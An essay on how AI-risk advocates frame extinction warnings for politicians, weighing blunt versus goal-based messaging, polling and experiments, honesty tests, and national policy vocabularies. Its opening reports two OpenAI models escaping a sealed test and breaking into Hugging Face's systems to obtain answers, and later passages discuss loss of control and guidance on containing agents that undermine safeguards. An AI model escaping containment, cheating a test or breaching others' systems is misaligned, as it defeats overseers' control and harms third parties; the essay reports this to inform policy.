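In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. According to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), the models were taking a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers. An advocate could present this story to a minister as a warning about cyberattacks, which the minister already has a duty to prevent, or as an early sign that people may lose control of AI and that everyone could die. Both versions use the same facts but differ in their frame, which is the aspect of the issue that a message puts first.

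*AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes campaigners as divided between those who work on the harms AI already causes and those who put extinction first. The tactical argument is only about which concern to raise first. Many people who fear extinction would still rather open with security, jobs, growth or children, because they think more listeners will act.

### The case for saying it plainly

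Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners copy the speaker's attitude, so an advocate who seems embarrassed by the idea of extinction makes them embarrassed by it too. He describes a dinner where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning anyone gave was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

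Soares also thinks a mild request makes a grave warning harder to believe. When people say everyone might die but ask only for annual reports, he argues, listeners notice the mismatch and suspect another motive, even if they can't say what is wrong. His argument is about the content of the message, not its tone, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash.

His evidence is mostly the reception of the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But most elected officials declined to comment. None of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public, and private praise is weak evidence that the message worked.

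ControlAI takes the same approach with legislators. Its *2025 Impact report* says that the group tells them what is at stake "without mincing words", and that one in three of the British lawmakers in its early briefings then backed its campaign. García Martínez says the aim is common knowledge, so that politicians know about the danger and know that their colleagues do too.

Other advocates argue that the main obstacle is a lack of political will. Governments already have plenty of sensible proposals, such as outside testing and incident reporting, but few ministers believe in the danger those proposals are meant to reduce. More research papers won't convince them, so somebody has to tell them directly, probably several times. A measure that officials adopt without knowing its real purpose is also easy to drop when it becomes inconvenient, because nobody in the department can explain why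 it should stay.

### What researchers were saying in late 2026

By then, prominent people were also stating the risk plainly. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Speaking for himself and not for the foundation, he told an audience in Toronto on 9 November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The summary of his lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) says the chance would be like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast as they could. He expects them to be more careful, but thinks they should probably slow down now.

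Even a candid speaker who calls a risk "high" can leave listeners unsure how high. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that two months earlier Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. He has since become more worried about the pace of AI research, so he may now have a higher figure in mind, but he told the audience that any figure was a subjective opinion.

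Geoffrey Hinton, who introduced the lectures, was due to brief the leaders of the 27 EU countries in Dublin that Friday. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that he used to scare people by talking about ten years, and that Christiano's talk of 18 months now scared him. The same session included the head of the French AI company Mistral, speaking on competitiveness. Most of the leaders had come to discuss catching up with the United States and China, so Hinton would have to raise AI risk with listeners who already had a different goal.

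Advocates can say that some of the best-known researchers hold these views, but not that the whole field puts extinction first. When a survey asked AI researchers what worried them most, only about 3% of 3,718 responses mentioned an existential threat, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. More mentioned controlling future AI, and many more mentioned how people use it. A researcher who thinks extinction is quite possible could still have named a different main worry, such as fraud.

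### The case for starting from the listener's goals

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests treating politicians' interest in AI safety as fixed for the moment and looking for policies that reduce AI risks while serving something else they want. AI that speeds up vaccine development would promote growth and protect against pathogens designed with AI. A government team that can test frontier models would help ministers spot both useful and dangerous technology. Preparing for AI-assisted attacks on essential infrastructure is worthwhile whatever a minister thinks about the risk of extinction.

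She insists that such a policy must "genuinely" serve both goals, and rejects introducing safety measures under false pretences. She also wants other people to keep making the direct case for AI safety, and to have stronger proposals ready in case an incident makes politicians more interested. Soares could accept most of this, since he objects to advocates who never make the direct case.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that talking to the public about extinction may not be a viable way to build a movement. It gives three psychological reasons. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves itself within months feels unrealistic. And they engage best with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

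The paper discusses a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion even though its subject was mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that millions of viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If they are right, the obstacle is more a lack of real examples than a fear of death, and a real incident could partly remove that obstacle.

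### Whether the extreme message loses listeners

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children did well most consistently. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

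This method ranks messages against each other but can't show whether any of them works. For example, if 10 people in 100 would sign a petition without any message, 25 would sign after a message about extinction, and 30 would sign after one about jobs, the extinction message could still rank last even though it persuaded 15 more people to sign. Survey respondents also judged sentences rather than taking action. Focus groups suggested that worry about jobs seldom leads to political action, and many participants in them thought it was up to them to retrain.

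A British trial came closer to measuring action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The index probably compares the harms with each other, since the top harm scored exactly 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

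The essay's other evidence is weaker. The essay contrasts a London march about extinction, which drew about 300 people, with a petition of more than 1,800 names that stopped a data centre in a Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition is much easier than marching, and the townspeople were fighting a single local decision. The essay also cites the Seismic Foundation as its source that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the foundation, cite its polling to claim that concern has held steady at around 60%. An advocate should check what each poll asked before quoting either figure.

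The most useful recent clue comes from Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), which describes focus groups where conservative and liberal Americans turned a dial to show how they felt from moment to moment as they heard messages. In July, the script justified fears of catastrophe by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the Hugging Face story. Most participants had never heard it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

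The groups were small, and the firm also changed other parts of the script, including a new admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. Still, the result fits what Trippenbach and colleagues say about *The Day After*. It also suggests that their 2025 test, which came before the break-in, may understate how well the extreme message would work now.

ControlAI's success with lawmakers is consistent with these findings, because a politician in a briefing can ask what "loss of control" means and get an answer, while a survey participant gets only one sentence. The evidence supports being frank about extinction in a meeting and gives reasons to open a leaflet with something else. It doesn't show that hearing about extinction makes people less willing to act than hearing nothing.

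### Whether it crowds out present harms

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing now. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quotes the journal's advice to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 US participants, the second had 1,500 from the US and 1,500 from Britain, and the third had 4,800 from the US. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in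 the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, or how likely and how serious those harms would be. The table shows how reading about extinction affected these ratings, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 in the first experiment, +0.25 in the third |
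| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 in the first, +0.12 in the third (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 in the second, +0.07 in the third (both could be chance) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 in the second (borderline), +0.11 in the third (could be chance) |

Only one figure in the last three rows shows a fall, although we would expect falls in all three if reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms. That fall came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. The result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance after a correction for the study's many comparisons. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

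Hoes and Gilardi did not appear to want to defend warnings of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that Hoes called such warnings "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result.

The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee with time for six hearings on AI has to divide them among topics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Warnings about extinction might take hearings away from bias and fraud, or they might be the reason the committee holds six hearings instead of two. Someone could investigate this by counting hearings, but not by surveying the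 public.

### Winning a policy that misses the danger

*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, an essay for people in AI safety, warns that even if the milder message gets a law passed, it may be the wrong law. If ministers regulate AI because it could help terrorists make bioweapons, companies will remove the dangerous biology from their training data and keep building more capable systems. The ministers will think they have solved the problem. Advocates must then explain that they had a bigger worry all along, after the ministers have already spent their political capital and now have a reason to distrust the advocates.

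The essay also warns that talk of danger can make a technology more attractive. An official who hears that AI will soon be able to hack almost anything may want to build it first.

A reader replied beneath the essay with a rough calculation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will develop slowly enough for partial rules to help. If pushing for such rules has a 50% chance of averting disaster in that case and none otherwise, it succeeds 40% of the time. If a more drastic strategy has a 5% chance of working however fast AI develops, the partial rules are a much better bet. They stay ahead until the chance of slow development falls below:

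$$\frac{0.05}{0.5} = 10\%$$

All these numbers are guesses, but they show where the two sides disagree. Someone who expects AI to overtake people within a year or two, as Christiano thinks it might, has much less reason to settle for partial rules. The reader's strategies also overlap more than the calculation implies, because an advocate can ask for a modest law and explain the larger danger. The essay's writer has since said that it no longer fully represents their views.

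SB 1047 was a California AI safety bill that, by Soares's account, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened it, and the governor vetoed it. One of its drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that an even milder bill might have passed, while Soares concluded that the bill had been too timid. He quotes politicians who saw AI regulation as a handicap against China or a gift to big technology companies, and thinks they never understood that the bill was about extinction. He admits that both explanations fit what happened, so the case doesn't help decide between them.

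It is more useful to examine the proposed measures than the arguments used to promote them. In the first round of the Engagious tests, people supported six specific measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The firm's recommended list includes government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a way to switch a system off in a crisis. A voter who cares only about fraud can support all three, and they would still be of some use if a model tried to escape. Age checks for chatbots would not help in that situation, however popular they were.

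Some advocates hope that a narrow law will expand over time. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the example of Britain's Online Safety Act. Campaigners won public support for it after the death of Molly Russell, whose father spoke out about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. Ministers have since added new offences and extended the Act to AI chatbots. But these changes only cover more kinds of online harm, and the Act doesn't restrict the training of frontier AI. The essay says its least proven claim is that such laws overlap with frontier safety.

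### What happens to the speaker's credibility

Advocates who speak candidly about near-term risk can lose credibility if the harm doesn't occur, just as forecasters can when their headline date passes. If nothing terrible happens by November 2027, some politicians will remember Christiano's warning of meaningful risk within six to twelve months as a false alarm.

Advocates who lead with something other than extreme risk are more vulnerable to having their real aims discovered. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* suggests testing a plan by imagining a newspaper story about the campaign's real aims. The plan is bad if it would stop working once politicians had read the story.

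Advocates can also make claims outside their expertise. The essay cites a campaign group's web page claiming that criminals would probably use AI to hack everything and shut down the internet, causing society to collapse. The essay argues that a security specialist would have dismissed this, partly because defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and criminals gain little from an internet that doesn't work. An advocate who knows a lot about AI but little about labour economics runs the same risk by opening with jobs.

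No one has reliably measured which loss is larger. But one missed forecast can look like an honest mistake, while discovering a hidden motive gives people a reason to doubt everything else the advocate has told them.

### A test for an honest frame

An advocate can check a frame with two questions:

- Would you still support the policy if the goal you name were its only effect?
- Would your listener feel deceived on learning your main motive?

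A frame is honest if the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. Speakers don't have to disclose every motive at every meeting, but if knowing their main motive would change the listener's decision, they should disclose it beforehand.

**Grid resilience** can be an honest argument for a rule requiring electricity network operators to practise running the grid by hand, in case an AI-assisted attack disables their control software. An advocate who mainly fears losing control of AI would very probably want this rule even if all it did was shorten blackouts. An engineer who learned of that fear might find it odd but would have no cause to feel cheated, because the drills would do what the advocate said. The same argument fails for licences to train large AI models, because hardly anyone whose only goal was to prevent blackouts would start with licensing.

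**Competition with China** is the hardest case. An advocate in Washington could argue for restricting exports of AI chips because the restrictions keep America ahead. Someone who believes that an American lead makes the world safer can say this honestly. But many people in AI safety want every country to slow down, including the United States, and might well oppose the restrictions if their only effect were to extend America's lead. A senator who voted for the restrictions to win the race would feel tricked on learning that the advocate wanted to stop it. Opponents of regulation can also easily use the same goal to argue their side. Soares quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would set the United States behind China and that the country should be "doing everything possible to unleash competition".

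Protecting AI models from theft is a better choice. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's worry that if a company built a very powerful model and held it back for safety reasons, someone might steal it. Better security would therefore make it possible to slow down, and it would also keep American models out of Chinese hands. An advocate could support it for either reason alone. A senator who opposes any slowdown might still object to the first reason, so the advocate should be open about it. Advocates can also reach people who worry about China without appealing to the race. In the Engagious groups, some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

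**Child safety** usually passes the first question. Most advocates would support an age limit for AI companions even if it did nothing except protect children. The second question is harder. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend messages about children partly because they could create demand for wider measures against AI risk. A mother who has lost a child, and who gives evidence to a committee alongside a campaign group, may feel used if she later finds that the group saw her story mainly as a way to get frontier AI regulated. The group could tell her at the start:

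> We want a law that makes AI companies report serious harm to a child and any case in which an AI system escapes its developers' control. Our group exists because we fear that people could lose control of AI altogether. You do not have to share that fear to support the part about children. If that is the only part you support, we will say so whenever we use your name.

Some parents will walk away after hearing this, but a journalist who reads the group's website can't later turn the rest against the campaign.

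The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends listening to people's existing worries first, because many of them are connected to control. Someone who fears losing a job to AI, for example, may really fear losing a say over their own life. The advocate can then move from that worry to the larger one in the same conversation, calling it "human extinction" rather than using jargon. This approach should normally be acceptable, but the advocate should still check that the connection is real, because most people who worry about losing their job are worried about paying the rent.

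### Warnings from people with something to gain

Listeners can apply the same test to the people who warn of extinction. AI companies gain if investors believe their products are immensely powerful, and they may also gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* describes the doom message as a pitch that frightened investors into funding AI companies. JD Vance raised the concern about rules in a statement that Soares quotes, saying regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents".

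The suspicion resurfaced in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly backed him, saying that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone and that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), this came weeks before a stock market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took it for either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing".

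A company can profit from a warning that its staff sincerely believe, so sincerity doesn't answer the objection that such warnings are advertising, though telling customers that the maker can't control the product would be a strange way to advertise it. Safety organisations have interests too. Infobae repeats a point from the website Gizmodo that some of them raise money and that urgency helps, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. Soares's essay on courage ends by asking readers to pre-order his book.

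*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. It offers a simpler explanation, which is that people invested because ChatGPT impressed them, and the rapid progress that followed made others afraid. The paper concedes, however, that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could draw attention away from present harms.

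García Martínez also replied to suspicious politicians by asking them to consider what people give up when they issue a warning. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and Coxon gave up his job. Christiano has a connection to declare, because he sits on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, but he is asking for a slowdown that would cost OpenAI money. People who offer reassurance can have interests too. Jensen Huang, who led the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that Hinton's figure of 10% for extinction was "not grounded on science". A slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips. Huang could still be right despite that interest, as Hubinger could be despite Anthropic's flotation.

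The charge that a policy would entrench large companies is about the policy's design, so an advocate can answer it with figures. A licence costing every AI developer £2 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue from a company with sales of £10 billion and 40% from a start-up with sales of £5 million, so the critics would have a good point. If the licence applied only to companies with sales above £500 million, the start-up would pay nothing. The threshold might still be a barrier as the start-up grew, which is a reason to make the fee rise gradually.

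For most audiences, though, advocates should rely less on the companies' word. One sign of this is that conservatives in the Engagious groups shrugged off three chief executives but took the Hugging Face break-in seriously. An advocate who needs to quote an insider should state the insider's financial interest in the same sentence as the warning: "Evan Hubinger, who works for Anthropic and may profit from its success, says it has no plan for controlling superintelligence." A sceptical listener will then have less to expose and can consider whether Hubinger is right.

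## How the case differs between countries

Officials' existing priorities depend partly on which government they work for. Official documents in the United States, Britain, the European Union, China and India all deal with AI that acts outside human control, but they describe it in different words. These governments also differ in who makes the decisions and what evidence those people expect.

| | Who decides | Words that carry weight | Words that provoke resistance | Evidence expected |
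|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | The White House and its agencies; Congress for new law | Leadership, innovation, security | "Safety" among some Republicans; "global governance" | Tests for specific threats, by evaluators the administration trusts |
| US states | Legislatures and governors | Transparency, privacy, catastrophic risk | "Federal preemption"; burdens on small firms | Published safety plans, incident reports, expert testimony |
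| Britain | Ministers, Parliament and each industry's regulator | Security, growth, resilience | "Red tape" | Safety cases and independent tests |
| European Union | The Commission proposes; Parliament and member states adopt | Health and safety, fundamental rights, "systemic risk" | Burdens on European companies | Technical files that show compliance with standards |
| China | The Communist Party leadership, then ministries and the internet regulator | *Anquan*, "controllable", development | Anything that sounds like containment | Official assessments against state standards |
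| India | The electronics ministry and each industry's regulator | Inclusion, development, trust | "Restraint"; rules written elsewhere | Results under local conditions |

### The United States government

The US institute that tests frontier AI has had three names in three years. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The headline of the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

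The first change removed "safety" from the institute's name but kept some of the safety work. Lutnick wanted the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security".

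*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) explains that some Republicans hear "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. The phrase has sometimes covered misinformation, diversity and climate change, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing all three from the Commerce Department's guidance on AI risk. An advocate who wants to prevent blackouts can avoid this argument by talking about blackouts instead of "AI safety".

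The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises the Action Plan as a call to remove onerous regulations, but the plan also recommended research into controlling AI systems, better evaluations, and preparations for AI incidents. An advocate can cite those recommendations to an official who would not read a paper on "AI safety". Later orders use the same vocabulary. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) links American leadership in AI to security and "dominance across many domains". A June 2026 order (Federal Register, 2026) aims to promote "AI innovation and security" by working with companies to protect computer systems from attack.

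On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". A week earlier, he had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same scope as the legal definition of artificial intelligence, so it includes spam filters until the law or a later order changes the definition. Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a new definition.

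"Superintelligence" usually means AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Suppose an advocate writes to a federal agency, "No one should deploy superintelligence without outside tests." The agency could read this as a rule for every AI product in the country, while a computer scientist would think it applied to no product yet on sale. The advocate should define the term in the same sentence or name the systems the rule would cover.

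Federal usage is also inconsistent. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that introduced a programme as an effort on Super Intelligence and then used "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Trump has called people who still use that term "the enemy". An advocate can't please both governments with one document, but could write "SI (artificial intelligence)" in the federal copy and "AI" in the state copy without changing the meaning.

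Federal officials discuss loss of control but seldom use that term. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, CAISI and two security agencies recently issued voluntary guidance on AI agents that act without instruction and undermine an operator's rules or safeguards. They recommend stopping the unwanted behaviour and confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work. An advocate could use this language almost unchanged for the town battery.

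The choice of evaluator matters as much as the wording. Officials had distrusted many of the groups best able to test AI because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". On the day of the renaming, however, Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord that recommends such assessments.

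Trump's AI accord has four layers: controls on the AI, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who checks them again, and a company board committee that oversees both. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary, sets no standard for the audits and does not name the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on evaluators they select. So an advocate who asks Washington for an "independent audit" should also specify who would choose the auditor.

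CAISSI's independence is in doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a White House office recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. An advocate can still brief its staff, but a proposal that depends on its published test results needs another source of evidence.

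### Congress and the states

Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November and will lead them from January. The main bill on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and accept independent audits. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, promises "clear rules of the road" and continued American leadership (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, sees audits and transparency as common ground between big developers and safety advocates (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

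The parties disagree more about what happens to state laws. The bill would have stopped states from adding duties for AI developers in the areas it covers. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, now wants a federal "floor", which would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to her changes and that she may go ahead without him. It also reports that House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, so the word "safety" is still usable in Congress.

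Industry groups call the state laws a "patchwork", and one trade group, CCIA, estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. State legislators are likely to hear "patchwork" as criticism of their work. The US Senate sided with them in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The White House still opposes some of these laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a December 2025 order that set up a Justice Department team solely to challenge them.

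Three states have passed laws on frontier AI:

| | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

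These details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California's law uses the phrase "loss of control" and requires developers to report a case that causes death or injury. But the California, New York and Illinois laws all regulate companies that build frontier models. None would require a network company to get an independent check before connecting an AI controller to a battery, so a state legislator who says "we already have a law" is only partly right.

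Other members of Congress want to go much further. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. An advocate for independent checks should say early in a meeting whether they support it, because people in Washington now associate the word "superintelligence" with both a presidential slogan and a proposed ban.

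### How AI becomes a party issue

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied when state legislators divide by party over AI. In December 2021, Schiff and Schiff followed up their email experiment by inviting 7,355 state legislators to take a survey. Only 129 (about 2%) took part, and 65% of them were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

Among those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern. Neither answer differed much by party. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about who should act and how. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving government more staff and expertise in AI. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans.

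With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 points. The 31-point gap is therefore probably real, but the parties could still differ substantially where the survey found no clear difference.

The researchers also read the hearings and votes behind four state laws:

- In Idaho in 2019, a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial would have required proof that the software was free of racial bias. Opponents denied that there was any bias. The Republican sponsor switched to arguing that nobody could see inside the "black box", dropped the bias requirement, and won unanimous support.
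- In Illinois in 2019, both parties backed a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. A 2021 amendment made some employers report applicants' race, and a small group of Republicans voted against it.
- In Colorado in 2021, a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Insurers testified against it, civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, and no academics appeared.
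- In Colorado in 2022, some Republicans supported limits on facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour, and only two witnesses opposed the bill.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude from these cases that AI tends to divide the parties in four situations: when a speaker ties it to an issue they already fight over, when the remedy expands government, when the witnesses belong to familiar opposing camps, and when the bill falls in a policy area where the parties are already divided. Advocates can sometimes choose the policy area, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping". In Colorado, adding schools to a bill on police technology helped move it away from the usual argument about crime.

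The study can't show which of these mattered most. The two Colorado bills, for example, differed in subject, remedy and witnesses. The researchers looked only at bills that passed, all before ChatGPT was released. They think agreement between the parties has since become harder, partly because AI companies' lobbying is now more organised.

Still, the warning signs are a useful checklist for the clause on battery controllers. Its sponsor in an American state could describe the problem as a controller operating outside the conditions its designers assumed, invite university engineers to testify, and ask for a hearing on reliable electricity instead of renewable energy. The sponsor might also get help from companies that could lose business to AI. In Idaho, a trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software could have reduced, helped draft the bill. Owners of gas plants that compete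 with batteries might support the battery clause for a similar reason, but they might also try to rewrite it to keep batteries off the grid.

The least divisive version of a bill may leave out something important. Idaho's law gave the public access to the software's workings but didn't require anyone to show that the software was fair. If the sponsor of the battery clause avoids all talk of fairness, the clause might allow a controller to protect the grid by cutting off the same street every evening.

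### Britain

Britain was the first to rename its AI Safety Institute, replacing "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. Kraus reports that the institute also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. A few days before the renaming, Britain refused to sign the closing statement of an international AI summit in Paris, partly because the statement did not address the "harder questions around national security", according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*.

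British ministers also consider risks other than attacks by people. RUSI quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The loss-of-control amendments of October 2026 are to a cyber security bill, so "security" now covers an AI that causes trouble without any attacker. But many engineers use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks. If the battery overheats because its neighbours bought electric cars, they would call that a safety failure, and a briefing that mentions only security might lead them not to test for it. The phrase "safe and secure" avoids this problem.

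Growth is the other main theme. In January 2025 the government published an AI Opportunities Action Plan, and British law requires many regulators, including Ofgem, to consider economic growth when they make decisions. An advocate can therefore expect to be asked whether an independent check would delay useful projects. "It would take about eight weeks, and the controller could run in shadow mode meanwhile" is a good answer if it's true. An advocate who claims the check would boost growth needs evidence that people adopt AI faster after an independent check.

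In the UK, ministers can propose a law, but the regulator for each industry usually decides what a company must show. Regulators such as the Office for Nuclear Regulation already know how to read a safety case. The AI Security Institute can supply test results, but it is a research body and doesn't license AI controllers.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is mainly a product safety law. Companies must show that a risky AI product meets the Act's requirements before they sell it or put it into use, much as they do for lifts and medical devices. The Act's stated aims are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while supporting innovation. The Commission proposed the Act, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it. National authorities enforce most of it, but the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

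In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model can cause such harm if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The phrase can easily mislead outsiders, because a banker thinks of one bank's failure bringing down others, and a grid engineer may think of a cascading blackout. A special-purpose battery controller does not pose a systemic risk under the Act, even if its failure would black out a city.

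In the EU, developers of the largest models can follow a code of practice from July 2025 that names four systemic risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines loss of control much as safety researchers do, so advocates in Brussels can use the term and cite an official text.

The battery falls under another part of the Act. AI that serves as a "safety component" in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water is "high-risk". The company that provides it must manage its risks, keep technical records and make sure people can interrupt the system. But the company can normally assess its own compliance, without an outside body. Requiring an independent check would therefore change European law, and an advocate would be wrong to tell officials that it merely applies the AI Act.

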